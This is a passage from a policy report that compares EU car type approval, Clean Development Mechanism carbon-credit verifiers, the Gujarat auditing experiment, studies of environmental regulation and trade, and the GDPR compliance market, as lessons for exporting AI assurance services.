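Unlike American law, European law required outside assessment of new cars. American manufacturers tested their own models and sent the results to the EPA, which repeated about 15 percent of the tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. In Europe, a new model needed type approval, a national authority's certificate that it met EU rules. A testing body accredited by that authority, called a technical service, carried out the test or watched the manufacturer do it.

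An approval from one EU country was valid in all the others, so car makers could choose any of 28 national authorities, as the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) pointed out. They could also choose the technical service. Most testing took place in the car makers' own laboratories, where they could test a new model many times before inviting anyone to witness the final test. A European Parliament inquiry found that the authorities and technical services made only the minimum checks the law required, and that their fees were a significant source of income, so a strict assessor risked losing business to a lenient one.

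EU law had banned defeat devices since 2007, but the authorities did not look for them. According to Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil*, the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities, which all appeared before the inquiry, had not checked how approved cars performed outside the narrow official test. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but the inquiry also concluded that these checks had not been done.

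Mutual recognition had in effect let countries export approvals. EU rules adopted after the diesel emissions scandal require each authority to recheck cars already on the road, unless it has granted no approvals. The Commission expected Luxembourg, which has almost no car industry, to check around five models a year, about as many as France or Spain. Countries that want to sell AI audits abroad often ask for mutual recognition, and they would need a way to stop assessors from competing by being lenient.

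The American system was also slow to catch Volkswagen, whose cars had passed the official test for years. But the EPA did not depend on car makers' goodwill for its income, and it could act on the new evidence. Volkswagen paid a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the United States, and had to repair most of its diesel cars or remove them from the market. By February 2019 no EU country had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors. Some countries used other laws. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the maximum under Dutch law for unfair commercial practices.

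### What Europe changed

Europe's new road test had the clearest effect. Diesel cars approved under the previous two sets of limits emitted on average about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against laboratory limits of 180 and 80. By November 2018, the German motoring club ADAC listed 463 diesel types that had passed the road test, which allowed 168 milligrams. The laboratory limit was still 80, so the improvement came from better checking, not a stricter limit.

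Manufacturers met the road limit mainly by fitting more effective exhaust treatment, such as systems that use urea to break down nitrogen oxides. That technology existed before the scandal, but weak checking had let car makers avoid paying for it, which must have reduced its suppliers' sales. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that strict rules spur innovation, therefore depends on checks as well as limits. If a company can satisfy a strict rule with clever software, it has little reason to buy or invent better technology.

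A separate 2018 reform, in effect since September 2020, changed how the EU supervises approvals. The Commission may now test cars itself, suspend approvals, order recalls and fine companies up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a member state has already fined them. It also reviews the work of national authorities. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registers, but only a fifth of these need an exhaust test, so the Netherlands could have to run as few as three exhaust tests a year. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year, roughly the number the EPA tested between 2009 and 2013.

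Recognised outside groups may also run tests, although portable equipment costs around €80,000 and laboratory tests cost more. The new road test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7 degrees Celsius, so manufacturers could design cars to perform well only under the conditions it covers. Manufacturers may still choose the country in which they apply for approval, and they still pay for the tests. In an experiment in India, changing who paid pollution auditors made their reports more truthful.

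Stricter checking has also brought work to the instrument makers. Horiba expects new rules such as Euro 7, the next set of European limits, to increase demand for gas analysis, and it has launched a portable analyser that can measure the additional pollutants they cover. It has good reason to make its instruments accurate, because a car maker that relied on a falsely low reading could be in trouble when a regulator repeated the test. Technical services had less reason to be strict, because their customers wanted a pass and European regulators rarely repeated the test before 2015. Where the EU AI Act requires a notified body, AI developers will also choose and pay their assessors, so foreign buyers will have more reason to trust the certificates if regulators retest AI systems already in use.

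## Verifying carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon-credit scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, depended on auditors more than car approval did. Every project had to hire a private auditor before it could earn credits, so the rules created demand for auditing. A few European companies won most of this work, nearly all of it abroad, but the two largest had given it up within about ten years.

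### How a project earned credits

The protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing countries. Under the CDM, a project that cut emissions in a developing country could earn credits, which companies and governments in industrialised countries bought and used to meet their own limits. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas.

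Suppose a company wanted to build a wind farm in India. It wrote a design document that estimated how much pollution the wind farm would avoid and argued that the project was additional, meaning that the company would not build it without the income from credits. It then hired an auditor, or verifier, from a list of private bodies accredited by the CDM Executive Board, the United Nations body in charge. The verifier checked the document against the scheme's rules, a step called validation, and if satisfied asked the Board to register the project. Once the turbines were running, the company measured their output and reported the emissions saved. A verifier, normally a different one if the project was large, checked this report. This second step was called verification, and if it went well the verifier asked the Board to issue the credits. In simplified form:

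credits = emissions without the project − emissions with the project − extra emissions the project causes elsewhere

A verifier can check a running project's emissions with meters and invoices. The emissions that would have occurred without the project can only be estimated, and any error in that estimate changes the number of credits. AI assurance includes both kinds of question. Testing whether hiring software favoured men last year is like verifying a project's emissions, while judging whether a company's safeguards would prevent a disaster is more like validating the estimate.

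Most of the buyers were companies in the EU Emissions Trading System, which caps emissions from power stations and factories. The system let these companies use some CDM credits in place of EU permits. According to CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM*, the CDM saved them millions of euros.

### European auditors with clients in Asia

The Clean Development Mechanism's Executive Board had registered 819 projects by October 2007, more than twice as many as a year earlier (*Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism*, 2007). By October 2013 it had registered 7,366, with 51 percent in China and 20 percent in India (*Executive Board Annual Report 2013*).

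Companies that had long inspected ships, cargoes and factories did most of the auditing. Norway's DNV had validated close to half of the registered projects by late 2008, according to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*. SGS, a Swiss group, had verified almost half of all emission cuts by September 2009, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). Other large verifiers were the German inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD and the certification arm of the French group Bureau Veritas. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), a report by Germany's Öko-Institut for the conservation group WWF, covers 915 projects on which the Board reached a decision between April 2008 and March 2010. Nineteen verifiers submitted those projects, but only the five companies named here handled 40 or more each.

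Since projects had to be in developing countries, nearly all of this was export business. But the verifiers did some of it outside Europe. DNV ran its CDM work through several regional hubs, and SGS later considered moving its operation to India. European companies probably exported their reputation, methods and management more than the labour of European staff. The fees were also much smaller than the value of the credits traded, which Down To Earth's *UN suspended project verifier* put at $13 billion in 2008.

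An international treaty created the scheme and EU law supplied most of the buyers, so the market did not come from early regulation by the verifiers' home governments. The Board accredited companies from any country on the same terms, and the two leaders came from Norway and Switzerland, which were outside the EU. German verifiers benefited from being close to the buyers, but all five companies had long experience of inspection and offices around the world. DNV also moved early, and its *Carbon credit validation & verification* describes it as the first verifier accredited to verify projects in all the main sectors.

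### Suspensions

In November 2008 assessors visited DNV's office in Oslo and examined a sample of five projects. According to the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*, they found no evidence that the sector expert named on the validation work had contributed to it. In one case, the person who approved a verification was not qualified to do so. DNV had also failed to audit some of its own hubs. The Board suspended the company for eleven weeks, during which it could not take on new validations or verifications.

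The Board suspended SGS next, in September 2009, after noticing that the company had submitted inconsistent information about one project. The CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* lists six failings, including that internal reviewers missed gaps in draft reports. The Board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits issued. The suspension lasted twelve weeks. In March 2010 the Board suspended TÜV SÜD and KEMCO, a Korean verifier.

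Many of the failings concerned staff qualifications and record-keeping. In a more serious case, Schneider and Mohr report that one of the four verifiers had approved projects while doubting whether they were additional, and that the Board questioned whether the company could give an opinion free of undue pressure.

The penalties were mild. A DNV spokeswoman said the company had not lost any clients, according to *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*, a Reuters report reposted by River Resource Hub. The Board could make verifiers replace credits that should not have been issued, but had never done so by mid-2010.

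Schneider and Mohr also graded the five largest verifiers from A to F, according to how the Board treated the projects each had approved. The Board registered only 36 percent of these projects without question. It asked for corrections to 57 percent and rejected 7 percent. Some corrections resulted from rules the Board issued after the verifier had finished, so the figures exaggerate the verifiers' carelessness. But about 80 percent of the rejected projects had failed to show that they were additional. Some Chinese hydropower developers, for example, had assumed that their plants would sell 20 to 25 percent less electricity than they generated, which made the plants look unprofitable without credits. TÜV NORD earned the best grade, a D, and Bureau Veritas the worst, an F, yet the Board had never spot-checked Bureau Veritas. The five companies' results were fairly close, which suggests that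 they shared a problem.

### The collapse in demand

The price of a credit fell from more than €10 in early 2011 to well under €1 by the end of 2012. Recession had cut industrial emissions in Europe, so companies needed fewer credits, while the supply kept growing. The EU also limited how many credits companies could use and excluded most projects registered after 2012. Developers hurried to register before the deadline, so verifiers were very busy just before their market disappeared. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive Board Annual Report 2012* (2012) lists 4,884 registered projects in October 2012, and the total rose by about half in the next twelve months.

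DNV, by then merged and renamed DNV GL (2014), announced its withdrawal that February. It called itself the largest CDM verifier, but the number of projects had fallen to less than a tenth of the previous year's total, too few to support the qualified staff that accreditation required. SGS followed in June. In *Withdrawal from the CDM Market* (2014), it blamed the shrinking market and the costs and risks of accreditation, and added that moving the work to India no longer made commercial sense. Both companies continued to offer services for other emissions trading schemes.

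Accreditation contributed to both exits because it requires a verifier to keep experts in every sector it covers, even those where it has no projects. These strict standards kept unqualified firms out, but they also made it expensive for good firms to wait for a recovery.

The table shows what happened to the five leaders. Its last column uses the accreditation list in the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC)'s *Synthesis report of the annual activity reports* (2025).

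| Company | Home country | Grade in 2010 | Suspension | Accreditation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | Norway | E+ | November 2008 to February 2009 | None; left in 2014 |
| SGS | Switzerland | E+ | September to December 2009 | None; left in 2014 |
| TÜV SÜD | Germany | E+ | From March 2010 | Through an Indian subsidiary |
| TÜV NORD | Germany | D | None by July 2010 | Through its German company |
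| Bureau Veritas | France | F | None by July 2010 | Through an Indian subsidiary |

Of the 29 verifiers on the 2025 list, eleven are in China and seven in India, including the two subsidiaries in the table and the British Standards Institution's arm in Hong Kong. The work had moved to the countries where the projects were. It had also shrunk, from 565 verifications that led to credits in the year to June 2023, when the scheme was still winding down, to 34 in the year to June 2025. At $20,000 each, the upper end of the fees that verifiers reported, those 34 would bring in less than $700,000 for the whole industry.

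The skills outlasted the market. Nearly all the remaining verifiers also check emissions under other schemes, most often the Verified Carbon Standard, a private programme whose credits companies buy largely by choice. Several told the secretariat that their CDM experience helped them enter these schemes and that their UN accreditation reassured clients. The CDM therefore left a credential with some value abroad, although much of that value now goes to Chinese and Indian companies.

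### Doubtful credits and the auditors who approved them

The European Commission paid for a large study of whether the credits represented real emissions cuts, and published it in April 2017. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined the scheme's rules and how each type of project had applied them. They concluded that 85 percent of the projects, and 73 percent of the credits that projects could have generated between 2013 and 2020, had a low likelihood of being additional and not overestimated. Only 2 percent of projects and 7 percent of potential credits had a high likelihood.

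Most of the doubtful projects were wind farms and hydropower plants. Credits probably decided few of these investments, because the income from them was small compared with construction costs and many projects were already profitable thanks to subsidised electricity prices. Projects that captured methane from landfills or destroyed industrial gases were more convincing, since there was little other reason to build them. But some types had other faults, such as rules that gave them too many credits.

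The percentages are judgements about types of project, so they do not show that any particular wind farm was a sham. The International Emissions Trading Association, which represents companies in carbon markets, objected to the study in a letter to two of the researchers. IETA (2017) argued that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that the scheme had steadily improved. Cames and colleagues agree that it brought money and new technology to developing countries and that some rules got better. But they found no overall improvement in the credits, because the mix of projects had shifted towards the doubtful types and the Board had simplified some of the tests.

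Verifiers had a financial reason to be lenient because the developer chose and paid them, and could hire a different verifier for its next project. Economists call this a client-pays conflict of interest, and car makers had the same influence over the bodies that approved their vehicles. Someone who buys bad steel complains, but a power company could meet its legal limit just as well with a doubtful credit as with a sound one. Neither the buyer nor the seller lost anything if a verifier was wrong, so only the Board had a reason to object, and it mostly checked documents that developers and verifiers had sent in.

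The conflict of interest does not explain all the doubtful credits. Some rules accepted whole categories of project as additional without further proof, so even an independent auditor would have had to approve them. Developers also knew far more than anyone else about their own plans. It is unknown how much difference paying auditors another way would have made, because all CDM verifiers worked under the same payment system.

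### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in India made that comparison for factory pollution, which an auditor can measure directly. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (around $500 at the time), but the sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

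In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor instead of letting the plant choose one, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

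Under the old system, audit reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the invented readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

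The new system made such false passes about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest reductions. They had good reason to, since the regulator regularly punished serious violations and had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

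Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. An auditor who earns more can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and back-checks do less good if plants can keep hiring the most lenient auditor. The results also come from one Indian state, over two years, with a cooperative regulator.

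The experiment shows that an auditing industry can be busy and certified yet largely useless, so a large number of audits in a country is poor evidence that its auditors have skills foreign customers would want. It did not measure exports. The auditors worked for local plants under a state rule, and no foreign customer bought their reports. The CDM shows that auditors can win half of a world market while regulators doubt their work, at least when buyers need only a valid certificate.

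Paying auditors differently would also change how they compete abroad. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat system than it needed, and the average fee was almost twice the old one, although the extra work used up most or all of the increase. But if a regulator assigns the auditors, a foreign firm can't win customers by being cheaper or more accommodating. It has to get onto the regulator's list, as verifiers did with the CDM Executive Board, and then be assigned work. A country that hopes to export AI audits would benefit if foreign regulators opened their lists to its firms, but those firms might earn more in countries that let developers choose their auditors.

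## Statistics on environmental rules, exports and relocation

Danish turbines, German solar panels and carbon verifiers are striking cases, which can be a poor guide to what usually happens. To find the usual pattern, economists have used data on many countries and companies to test whether strict environmental rules raise exports, lead companies to invent more or drive polluting industries abroad. Their data cover goods, patents and factories but hardly ever auditing services, so the results apply to AI assurance only by analogy.

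### Exports of environmental goods

Countries with strict environmental rules tend to specialise in environmental products. Sauvage (2014), in the OECD paper *The Stringency of Environmental Regulations and Trade in Environmental Goods*, found this using several measures of strictness, and also within single sectors such as solid waste and wastewater treatment. Sauvage's explanation follows the same causal steps as the argument for AI assurance, with equipment in place of audits.

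The pattern does not show whether strict rules or export specialisation came first. A country that already makes good filters and pumps may find strict water rules easier to pass because its manufacturers will profit from them. Specialisation is measured relative to a country's other exports, so it can rise only because those exports fall.

Costantini and Mazzanti (2011), in *On the green and innovative side of trade competitiveness?*, used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them. They applied it to exports from the EU's 15 older members (counting Belgium and Luxembourg as one) to 145 countries between 1996 and 2007. In simplified form, with most quantities in logarithms:

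exports = a × exports in the two previous years + b × size of both economies − c × distance + d × exporter's patents + e × exporter's energy taxes a year earlier

The elasticity e is the percentage change in exports associated with a 1 percent change in energy taxes as a share of tax revenue. It was about 0.35 for high-technology goods and 0.38 for medium-low-technology goods, which include the products of many energy-intensive industries. If the share rose by a tenth, say from 5 to 5.5 percent, high-technology exports would be about 3.5 percent higher the following year. Costantini and Mazzanti found no significant effect for the other two groups of manufactures.

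The results for environmental goods, which covered 158 product categories, were less stable. Energy taxes were associated with higher exports in some versions of the model, but the association disappeared when Costantini and Mazzanti added total research spending or patents on environmental technology. The association with environmental taxes was more robust. The researchers concluded that policy helped green exports, but that companies' environmental innovation helped more.

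For this report, the model's main weakness is that it leaves out the importing countries' rules. Costantini and Mazzanti tried stand-ins such as falling carbon dioxide emissions and reported little change in the results, but these are only rough measures of actual laws. Without good data on foreign rules, nobody can tell whether a German filter sold in Poland because German law had made it better or because Poland had just passed a similar law. A tax is also quite different from a requirement to hire a tester.

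*The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) supports both the weak and the strong form of the Porter hypothesis. It found that regulation did more for innovation and exports in countries with high pollution intensity, which is usually pollution per unit of output. This resembles the demand advantage in lead-market theory, since customers in those countries have more pollution to reduce. It would suggest that AI rules do most for exports where companies already use a lot of risky AI, although a finding about whole countries' pollution may not apply to AI.

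Foreign rules can also change what exporters do at home. *Stepping up to the Mark?* (Hanley and Semrau, 2022) found that companies in 14 European countries were more likely to adopt environmental innovations if they were exposed to importing countries with strict environmental policies. Some of these companies may have chosen strict markets because they were already clean. But if part of the effect is causal, a large market's rules create demand for compliance help in the countries that sell to it, and consultants in those countries may be the first to benefit.

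### Whose rules inventors follow

In a 2006 comparison of the United States, Japan and Germany, the economist David Popp found that inventors patented more air-pollution controls for power plants when their own country's rules became stricter, but did not respond to foreign rules. *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* (Popp, 2006) found that American companies had to do their own research before American plants adopted foreign inventions. A country that regulates late may therefore still need local engineers to adapt foreign inventions. However, the comparison covered only three countries, and power-plant equipment often needs fitting to a particular plant and fuel.

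Dechezleprêtre and Glachant (2014), in *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?*, tested the same question for wind power with much more data. They collected 16,649 patents from 84 patent offices and counted each invention once, even if it was patented in several countries. They related the number of inventions in each of 28 OECD countries between 1991 and 2008 to the growth of wind power there and abroad. They used this growth as a stand-in for policy because wind power cost more than conventional electricity at the time, so few people would have built turbines without government support.

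Inventors responded to both markets, but an extra unit of wind power at home had 12 times the effect of an extra unit abroad. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 1994 to 2005, the ratio was 28. The finding that the home market has a larger effect therefore looks more reliable than the exact ratio.

Even if a unit of demand at home prompts 12 times as much invention as a unit abroad, foreign demand can matter more in total because the rest of the world is so much larger than any one country. Suppose a country has 5 units of demand and all others together have 95. A 10 percent rise at home adds half a unit, which at a ratio of 12 has the same effect as 6 units abroad. A 10 percent rise everywhere else adds 9.5 units, so it would prompt more invention in that country. A small country's industry can therefore depend more on other governments than on its own, as Danish turbine makers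 did on California.

Dechezleprêtre and Glachant also studied what affects the transfer of inventions between countries. Inventors transferred about 0.7 percent more patents to countries where demand for wind power was 10 percent higher. One extra point on a ten-point scale of patent protection was associated with 11 to 29 percent more transfers, while stricter capital controls were associated with fewer. Auditors rarely depend on patents, but they face a similar barrier when a foreign regulator refuses to accept their reports.

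Patents don't record what engineers learn by building and repairing machines, and Dechezleprêtre and Glachant acknowledge that this kind of learning may be particularly important in wind power. Their table of the ten main inventor countries omits Denmark, even though the world's largest turbine maker is based there. Auditors' skills are also mostly unpatented, so a study of patents could completely miss a successful assurance industry.

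*Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016), a study of the EU's carbon market, has the best design. The market covers around 11,000 power stations and industrial plants that meet set criteria, such as a minimum capacity, so one company can be regulated while a similar one is not. Comparing such companies before and after the market opened in 2005 gives a fairly credible estimate of its effect. Regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent and did not cut back on other patents.

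That increase started from a low base. According to slides by Calel and Dechezleprêtre, the companies in the sample had filed over 25,000 patents, only 2 percent of which protected low-carbon technologies. The carbon market raised low-carbon patenting in Europe as a whole by nearly 1 percent. The method works less well for the largest polluters, because there are few unregulated companies of similar size to compare them with.

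Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no effect on patenting outside the regulated companies. That group would include suppliers of measuring equipment and other tools, so the result is a reason for caution about expecting a rule to spur innovation among suppliers. The evidence on suppliers is harder to interpret, though, because they often sell to both regulated and unregulated customers.

### European patents after the GDPR, the Green Deal and the AI Act

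Tomić and Dragičević (2026) extended this kind of research to digital law in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They tested the common complaint, made for instance in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, that EU rules hold back innovation. They counted applications to the European Patent Office in the fields affected by the GDPR, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the AI Act. The table shows the growth in average annual applications from the period before each measure to the period after it.

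| Measure and date used | Type of patent | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | Computer security and cryptography | 23% | 47% | 40% |
| Green Deal, 2019 | Climate technology | 20% | 3% | 25% |
| Green Deal, 2019 | Batteries | 55% | 40% | 125% |
| AI Act, 2021 | Core AI | 98% | 79% | 102% |

Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that EU patenting never fell, and that it grew faster than American patenting after the Green Deal and the AI Act. However, it grew more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world in every row. Absolute growth is easy to achieve in fields that were expanding everywhere.

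A more basic problem with the AI result is that the data end in 2021, three years before the Act became law. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, and some of that year's patent applications must have preceded the proposal. They argue that companies were responding to years of policy signals, because AI patents rose along with the number of EU policy documents on AI. But the document count can only go up, and AI patents were rising around the world for other reasons.

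Their more formal test is a synthetic control. It combines other countries into an artificial EU that matches the real one before the measure, and treats any later gap between the two as the measure's effect. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 comparison countries, as if that country had adopted the measure. The p-value is the share of the 12 results that are at least as extreme as the EU's. It was 0.25 for the GDPR, 0.75 for the Green Deal and 0.58 for the AI Act. Researchers usually want 0.05 or less, but the lowest possible value with 12 results is 1/12, or about 0.08, so this test could not have met that standard however large the real effect was.

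The GDPR also affected the comparison countries. Norway and the United Kingdom applied it themselves, and it affected American inventors because it applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Tomić and Dragičević regard the GDPR as their cleanest case because it came without a large subsidy programme. In the other two cases, EU funding rose with regulation (the correlation exceeded 0.95), and they say they cannot separate the two. Yet the EU fell furthest behind the United States in the GDPR case. The gap reverses if they count only higher-quality patents, which rose 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States. They define these as patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. A team spread over three EU countries therefore counts, but one spread over three US states does not, so the reversal may partly reflect growing cooperation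 within Europe.

They also estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. But they measure strictness with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers obstacles to competition such as licensing and state ownership. That index is a poor measure of privacy or AI rules.

The design cannot establish a causal effect in either direction. It gives fair evidence that the GDPR did not cause a collapse in European security patents, which counters the most alarmed critics. It does not support the idea that the AI Act helped European AI companies, and it offers no evidence about auditors, because patents do not measure their work.

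### How often polluting industries move

Many early studies of the pollution haven effect found little or no evidence of it. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor explained part of the reason in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). When an industry's dirtiest producers move abroad, the ones that remain are cleaner, so the industry's average compliance cost falls as imports rise. A simple comparison of costs and imports then hides the effect or even makes it appear reversed.

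Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. They used conditions in the states where each industry was located to predict its compliance costs, instead of relying only on the costs its companies reported. Net imports grew most in the industries whose costs had risen most. For the 20 hardest-hit industries, Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade. The data are old, and they cover one rich country and two neighbours that are easy to trade with, so the effect could be smaller across an ocean.

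Studies of total trade usually find much smaller effects. An OECD study of 23 established and six emerging economies found no evidence that a large gap between two countries' environmental policies significantly affected their overall trade in manufactured goods. According to Transport & Environment's *Tighter environmental standards don't hurt competitiveness*, the OECD's chief economist, Catherine Mann, said that such policies were "simply not the major driver of international trade patterns". These findings are compatible with Levinson and Taylor's, since total trade can stay steady while a few industries shrink and others grow.

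Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reached a similar view in their 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. They found that countries that regulated first suffered small short-run losses of trade, jobs, plants and productivity, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Transport costs, closeness to customers and the quality of local workers mattered more than the rules did. Like Rennings, they doubted that the gains from innovation covered the cost of complying. But most governments have kept their rules fairly mild for the industries most likely to leave, so these findings may understate the effects of a severe rule.

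*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 studies. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of countries or regions than in studies of single plants, companies or industries, possibly because other companies in the same country, including those that sell equipment or advice, gain what the regulated companies lose. But the studies measured productivity and competitiveness in many different ways, so governments cannot use the combined results to predict how much their countries would export.

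### Why mobility matters more than average cost

A company's compliance bill does not decide by itself whether the company leaves. Roughly, it leaves if:

compliance cost avoided > cost of moving + extra cost of serving customers from abroad + profit lost from customers it can no longer reach

Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that the American manufacturing industries with the highest pollution control costs were also the least able to move. This helps explain why studies that average over all industries find so little effect from environmental rules. For example, a cement works that spends $10 million a year on pollution controls would have to abandon its kilns and quarry to relocate, then ship a heavy, cheap product back to its old customers. A small software company that spends $1 million a year on audits may need only a new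 office.

Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule applies to. Most factory rules apply where the goods are made. A steelmaker that moves abroad escapes them and can still sell to its old customers, though the government may charge importers for the pollution from making the steel, as the EU has begun to do for carbon. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to companies that serve the European market, wherever they are based. An AI developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters, but it can withhold its product from that market. In 2024, Meta said it would not offer its future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and Apple held back AI features there. Both companies blamed regulation.

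For software, then, the last term in the formula is usually the largest, though it is much smaller for a small country than for the EU. A rule on training models that applied only to work done inside the country would be different, because a developer could rent computers elsewhere and still sell to the same customers. An average compliance cost for the whole AI industry would hide these differences, as well as how much an assurance firm's income might depend on two or three large developers.

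A strict rule gives auditors no reason to leave the country, because they don't have to comply with it themselves. But they can read documents, interview staff by video and run tests over a network from almost anywhere, so foreign firms can enter the market without building a factory. Domestic auditors get some protection from their knowledge of local law and language, and from accreditation rules that require a local office. If auditors had to test models inside a developer's own secure building, they would have to work in the developer's country, which may not be the country that made the rule.

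## The GDPR and the privacy-compliance industry

Privacy compliance is a closer parallel to AI assurance than factory goods are, because its suppliers sell software and advice. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries including Brazil, Kenya and Thailand have since passed similar laws. If writing strict rules that other governments copy creates exporters at home, European firms should have done well selling privacy compliance.

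### Duties that companies could meet without an auditor

The GDPR requires most organisations to keep a written record of what personal data they hold, why they hold it and who receives it. Before doing anything likely to put people at high risk, such as using health data on a large scale, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment, which describes the plan, weighs the risks and lists the safeguards. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer, who may be an outside contractor, advises on the law and deals with the regulator.

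The most visible demand was for tools to manage consent. An older EU directive already required websites to ask before storing tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person from site to site. The GDPR defined valid consent more strictly and added the threat of large fines. Many websites then turned to consent management platforms, which display the cookie banner and record each visitor's choice.

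Very little of this involved third-party auditing. No company has to hire an independent auditor before it uses personal data. Cloud providers and others that process data for customers must let those customers inspect them or send an auditor, but many offer an existing security certificate instead. Certification under the GDPR itself is voluntary, and a certificate does not reduce a company's legal responsibility. Luxembourg's regulator adopted the first national certification scheme in May 2022, four years after the law took effect. The GDPR mostly created work for programmers, lawyers and consultants, whereas car approval and carbon credits had guaranteed work for assessors.

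### Where the suppliers are

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found 44 privacy software vendors in 2016, according to AdExchanger's *The Privacy Tech Vendor Landscape Exploded In 2021* (2021). Its list grew from 51 to 99 during 2017, and Bracy (2017), in *Privacy Tech Vendor Report, v1.4, expands as quickly as the marketplace*, attributed much of the growth to the GDPR. The last edition, the IAPP's *Privacy Tech Vendor Report* (2022), lists 364 vendors. Some of the increase probably came from vendors hearing about the list and asking to join it.

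Three months before the GDPR took effect, Xconomy's *Europe's New Data Privacy Rules Nourish U.S. Privacy Tech Sector* (2018) described firms across the United States that were already selling help complying with it. TrustArc of San Francisco, formerly TRUSTe, had been certifying websites' privacy practices since the 1990s. SAS, a large analytics company in North Carolina, mapped the personal data on clients' networks, and Integris, a Seattle start-up founded in 2016, automated clients' record-keeping.

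OneTrust, which became the largest supplier of privacy management software, started in Atlanta in 2016. The market researcher IDC estimated that OneTrust had 35.5 percent of the world market in 2019, after growing 141.6 percent in a year, according to OneTrust's *IDC Releases First Worldwide Data Privacy Management Software Market Shares Report*. OneTrust was still first in 2023, although IDC's *Worldwide Data Privacy Compliance Software Market Shares, 2023* (2024) reports stronger competition.

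Business Wire names the 11 suppliers that IDC assessed in 2021. Two are European: Collibra, which began in Brussels, and the French company Smart Global Governance. Most of the others are based in the United States. IDC and the IAPP are both American and may have overlooked some European firms, and the IAPP's entries often omit a vendor's home country. The lists are good evidence that American companies lead in privacy software, but they don't show Europe's exact share.

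European firms are easier to find among the advisers. In the IAPP's *Privacy Vendor List*, whose entries the vendors write themselves, Actecil of France, activeMind of Germany and AdValor of the Netherlands all offer outside data protection officers. Germany began requiring many companies to appoint such officers in the 1970s, so its consultants had decades of practice before the rest of the EU adopted the idea. But an officer has to deal with a national regulator and the client's staff, usually in their own language, so this remains mostly a domestic compliance trade.

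One GDPR duty creates exports directly. Most companies that serve people in the EU but have no office there must appoint a representative in the EU. Prighter of Vienna, which is listed in Stanford Law School's directory *privacy Companies*, sells this service to clients that are foreign by definition. It can earn money abroad even if no other country copies the rule. But a representative mainly passes on messages and keeps copies of records, and this work is unlikely to support a large industry.

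### The market for cookie banners

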